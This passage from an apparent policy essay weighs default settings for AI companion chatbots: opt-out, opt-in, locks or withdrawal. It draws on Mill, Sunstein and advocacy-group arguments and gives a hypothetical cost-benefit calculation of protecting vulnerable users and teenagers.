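There is also a case for stricter defaults for teenagers than for adults. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Stuart Mill held that anyone who wants to restrict a sane adult for that adult's own good has to justify it, whereas with a child the burden is on those who object to the restriction.

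An adult in a mental health crisis is a harder case. Mill describes a man about to cross a damaged bridge. Under soft paternalism, a bystander may stop him to check whether he knows about the damage, but must let him cross if he knows and still wants to. A chatbot could likewise explain the risks before switching on a companion. But someone in a manic episode may understand the warning and still make a choice they would not make when well.

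### Parents' tools or protective defaults

ITIF wants lawmakers to encourage parental controls instead of banning chatbots for minors or limiting their time by law. It argues that families differ and that a feature harmful to one child may be valuable to another. With parental controls, parents could set a time limit, filter content or reduce flattery as their own child needs. ITIF also stresses that children could lose a source of mental health advice. It cites a Stanford study in which one in eight adolescents used chatbots for such advice, and notes that a chatbot is available when a trusted adult isn't.

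OpenAI makes a similar case for letting teenagers use ChatGPT. It reports that nearly nine in ten of its teenage users use it for learning, information, building skills or productivity in a given week. It compares keeping teenagers off AI until they are 18 to keeping an earlier generation off the internet. OpenAI gains from having teenage users, and the figure doesn't show how much they learn. Taking the chatbot away could still be a real loss to them. But this argument supports access to a general chatbot, and a teenager can get help with algebra while the companion is off.

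Love146 (2026), an organisation that supports survivors of child exploitation, objects to relying on controls that families have to find. If a company releases a feature with its protections off, the child or parent has to turn them on. Love146 contrasts two recent product decisions. Apple's planned settings for children under 13 require a guardian's approval before a child opens a new website, downloads an app or communicates with a new contact. Meta switched on Instants, a feature for disappearing photos, in existing teen Instagram accounts, and anyone who didn't want it had to find the setting. Child-safety groups published instructions for turning it off within a day, but these probably reached mainly parents who were already paying attention.

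Parents also have to set up controls separately on each app. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Friend or Tool?* (2025) welcomes OpenAI's parental controls as a start but warns that parents have to manage different systems while teenagers find the weakest one. If parents had a 60% chance of setting up controls on any one app, independent of the others, only 13% of families whose teenager uses four apps would have controls on all of them (0.6⁴). The real share would be higher, because a parent who sets up controls on one app is more likely to do so on the next.

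ITIF and the child-safety groups disagree less about defaults than their arguments suggest. ITIF praises a revised Senate bill, the CHAT Act 2.0, for replacing a ban with self-reported ages and protective settings on minors' accounts. As an example of good industry practice, it cites a Meta rule that, by its account, bars teenagers from AI characters unless a parent approves. Such a rule would be a lock, since teenagers could not lift it themselves. The two sides mainly disagree about whether the law should require such protections and whether companies should have to check everyone's age to apply them.

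The child-safety groups have the better argument on defaults, because optional controls help only the families that use them. ITIF's evidence about what users want is also weak. It says many people preferred Meta's personalised feeds after the company offered a chronological alternative in 2023, but the personalised feed was the default. If ITIF is inferring this preference from people staying with the default, its reasoning is circular in the way Thaler and Sunstein warn about. ITIF is more persuasive on the drawbacks of age checks.

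### A worked comparison

In a hypothetical example, a chatbot with a companion character has 1,000,000 users, of whom 50,000 (5%) are vulnerable to harm from the companion. If the companion is on by default, 90% of users leave it on, whether or not they are vulnerable. If it is opt-in, 20% of the vulnerable users and 10% of the others turn it on.

| | Vulnerable users with the companion | Other users with it | Vulnerable share |
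| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On by default | 45,000 | 855,000 | 5.0% |
| Opt-in | 10,000 | 95,000 | 9.5% |

Opt-in reduces the number of vulnerable users with the companion by 35,000, or 78%. Their share of all companion users nearly doubles, to almost one in ten, but only because the number of other users falls by an even larger percentage. The vulnerable users who remain are also easier to help, because the company would have to check on 105,000 companion users instead of 900,000.

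The price is that 760,000 other users no longer have the companion. Let h be the average harm avoided per vulnerable user who no longer has it, and b the average benefit lost per other user who no longer has it. Opt-in does more good than harm if:

**35,000 × h > 760,000 × b**

**h ÷ b > 760,000 ÷ 35,000 ≈ 21.7**

If each of the other users loses something worth $1 over three months, opt-in has to prevent an average of about $22 of harm per vulnerable user to be worthwhile. Most vulnerable users would never have had a problem, so the harm is concentrated in a few. In the first companion example, 10% of vulnerable users who had the companion had a worrying conversation, compared with 2% of those who didn't have it. At those rates, opt-in would prevent 2,800 worrying conversations (35,000 × 0.08) at a total cost of $760,000, or about $271 each.

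Whether $271 is a good price for preventing one worrying conversation depends on what such conversations lead to. If one in a thousand contributed to a death that would not otherwise have happened, opt-in would cost about $271,000 per life saved, far less than governments commonly accept for safety rules. If they usually just wasted an evening, $271 would be expensive.

The loss to the other users may well be small. Someone who understands the companion but doesn't take a few seconds to switch it on can't value it much. But people who have never tried it may not know what they are missing, like the Google users who kept Bing after being paid to try it. One clear invitation would reduce that loss, though it would probably also lead more of the vulnerable users to switch the companion on.

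The next table changes only the uptake under opt-in.

| Uptake, vulnerable users | Uptake, others | Fall in vulnerable users with the companion | Vulnerable share of companion users | Break-even h ÷ b |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 10% | 89% | 5.0% | 19 |
| 20% | 30% | 78% | 3.4% | 16 |
| 20% | 10% | 78% | 9.5% | 22 |
| 40% | 10% | 56% | 17.4% | 30 |
| 80% | 10% | 11% | 29.6% | 152 |

The row with 40% and 10% is fairly realistic for a heavily promoted feature. When US banks had to make overdraft cover opt-in, 45% of the heaviest overdrafters signed up, compared with 11% of customers who had not overdrawn. If 80% of vulnerable users opt in, the opt-in default protects few of them and still leaves most other users without the companion.

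The definition of "vulnerable" can matter even more than uptake. If 20% of users were vulnerable, the break-even ratio would fall from 22 to about 4.6. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users show signs of emotional attachment in a given week. If only that share were vulnerable, the ratio would be about 760. A narrower group is likely to include more severe cases, so h would rise too, but nobody has measured by how much.

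The example also shows a weakness in Thaler and Sunstein's suggestion to use the default that the fewest people leave. If the companion is on by default, 100,000 users switch it off, compared with 105,000 who switch it on if it is off by default. Under their rule, the companion would stay on because 5,000 fewer people switch, regardless of how much harm each default causes.

The calculation leaves out several things. The 35,000 vulnerable users who don't switch the companion on are probably less drawn to it than the 10,000 who do, so they may already have been at lower risk. Some vulnerable users benefit from a companion, and some of the other 950,000 users will become vulnerable later.

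Adding up harms and benefits also assumes that many small pleasures can make up for one disaster. People who think no number of pleasant chats can outweigh a suicide would choose opt-in, or something stricter, at a much lower ratio of harm to benefit, while those who think adults shouldn't have to give up a feature because it is bad for others would demand a higher one.

### Comparing five regimes

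From least to most cautious, a company can leave a risky feature on with an opt-out, require users to choose, make it opt-in, lock it, or not offer it. For a protection such as a content filter, the order reverses.

| Regime | Harm it suits | Does the company need to identify the group at risk? | How a company could undermine it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On, with opt-out | Mild, and ends when the user turns the feature off | No | Hiding the switch |
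| Forced choice | Moderate, and users understand it | No | Slanting the question |
| Opt-in | Serious for a minority | No | Asking until users agree |
| Lock | Serious and hard to reverse | Yes, and someone suitable must hold the key | Pressing parents to agree, or neglecting the protection behind the lock |
| Not offered | Severe or irreversible | Yes, unless nobody gets the feature | Bringing it back under another name |

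A harm can be minor but hard to reverse. A chatbot's slightly irritating tone does little harm, and the user can change it in a moment, so it can be on by default. Training on someone's chats may also do most people little harm, but opting out later can't remove what a finished model has already learned, which is a reason to ask first. An AI companion is easy to switch off, but the user's attachment to it may remain, so a working off switch doesn't make the harm reversible.

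Forced choice is best when users know what they want and want different things. Carroll, Choi and colleagues (2009), in *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, modelled enrolment in pension plans. In the model, making people choose worked best when they tended to procrastinate and had very different savings preferences, while automatic enrolment worked better when they knew little about finance. *Active Choosing or Default Rules* similarly recommends weighing the effort of deciding against the cost of mistakes. Most adults could say how much violence they want in fiction, but a new user knows much less about what six months with an AI companion would be like, so it is better to start with the companion off and ask later.

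Of the five options, opt-in is the most cautious one that still lets everyone have the feature without the company needing to know who is vulnerable. This is its main advantage for adults, because no simple check can identify a lonely 40-year-old the way an age check can identify a 15-year-old.

Someone has to control a locked setting. A parent can do this for most teenagers, but most adults have nobody they would want in that role. They could control the lock themselves, much as gamblers can bar themselves from casinos. A user who knows they become dependent when they are depressed could ask the chatbot to keep companions off for six months, or to wait two days before acting on any request to switch one on. Hausman and Welch think such cooling-off periods can improve people's choices without pushing them towards either option. Probably few people would set up a lock like this in advance,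 but the company wouldn't have to guess anyone's state of mind.

A company's incentives can make opt-in ineffective even where it would otherwise be a good choice. If an AI companion brings in a lot of money, the company will probably push users to opt in, as banks did under the overdraft rule, so regulators would have to limit repeated requests or lock the setting.

Some writers would go further and remove dangerous options. Sunstein calls them coercive paternalists and names the philosopher Sarah Conly as an example. They argue that since people make mistakes that ruin their lives, it is odd to insist on leaving every choice open. Sunstein prefers nudges but might accept a ban when the evidence of harm is very strong.

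In the worked example, withdrawing the opt-in companion would affect the remaining 10,000 vulnerable users and 95,000 others. The break-even ratio for this step is only 9.5, lower than for the move to opt-in, but the two ratios aren't comparable. All of these 95,000 people chose to switch the companion on, so they would lose much more on average than people who never bothered to. The 10,000 are probably also at higher risk than the vulnerable users who left it off. A company would need evidence about these particular users before withdrawing the feature from adults. Withdrawing an erotic companion from 13-year-olds is a much easier decision, because they would lose almost no benefit.

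### What protection costs

Any default meant only for minors will also apply to some adults. Suppose that 100,000 of a chatbot's 1,000,000 users are under 18, and that its age prediction identifies 90% of them but misclassifies 5% of adults as minors. The chatbot would put 90,000 minors and 45,000 adults on restricted accounts, so a third of the restricted accounts would belong to adults. Identifying more minors would usually mean restricting more adults.

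When an adult is mistakenly given a restricted account, the harm depends on what the account lacks. Temporarily losing an AI companion is a minor complaint, but an adult who can't get frank information about drugs or sex may come to harm. According to ITIF, adults can correct the mistake in ChatGPT with a selfie. ITIF cites a 99.3% success rate from the age-estimation company Yoti, but that figure is for 13- to 17-year-olds, so it doesn't show how often the software rejects adults.

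Age checks can drive away vulnerable adults even when they work perfectly. ITIF notes that identity documents give more accurate results than a typed birth date but make people reveal who they are, and that some adults don't have them. Someone who wants to ask a chatbot about their drinking may give up if they first have to upload a passport. An opt-in default for everyone avoids this problem. In the worked example, 105,000 people would have to use a switch, and nobody would have to prove their age. However, a 14-year-old could use the switch too.

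A company could set a different default for each person, turning companions off only for those who seem lonely or unwell. According to The Regulatory Review's *Active Choosing versus Default Rules*, Sunstein has conceded that truly effective personalised defaults would require a huge amount of information, some of it private. He proposes letting people choose their own privacy settings. A companion company would then have to ask users whether it may look for signs of mental illness in their chats, and some of the people most at risk would refuse.

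Giving parents control over their children's settings creates another privacy problem. ITIF objects to a Senate bill that would collect logs of children's chats, because some parents don't have their children's best interests in mind and older teenagers need room to explore their identities. The same concern applies to the parental controls that ITIF recommends. A control that lets parents approve or refuse a feature without reading the conversations would avoid much of the harm, though a teenager might still be afraid to ask.

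The last drawback is that users may move to a product with weaker protections, as they could after Character.AI removed open-ended chat for teenagers. In the worked example, withdrawing the companion carries more of this risk than making it opt-in. The 35,000 vulnerable users who don't switch it on are unlikely to look for another one, but the 10,000 who do have shown that they want a companion and might look for one elsewhere if it were withdrawn.

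With the risks assumed in the earlier example of a teen companion app, withdrawing the companion would do these users more harm than good if more than about 44% of them moved to a less protected app. In that case, the company would protect them better by keeping the companion as an opt-in feature.

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights proposes that large AI developers and smaller platforms agree on minimum protections for teenagers, which would make switching between their products less dangerous. But a company that stayed out of the agreement could attract the users the others had turned away, so a voluntary minimum would be hardest to maintain for the most popular features.
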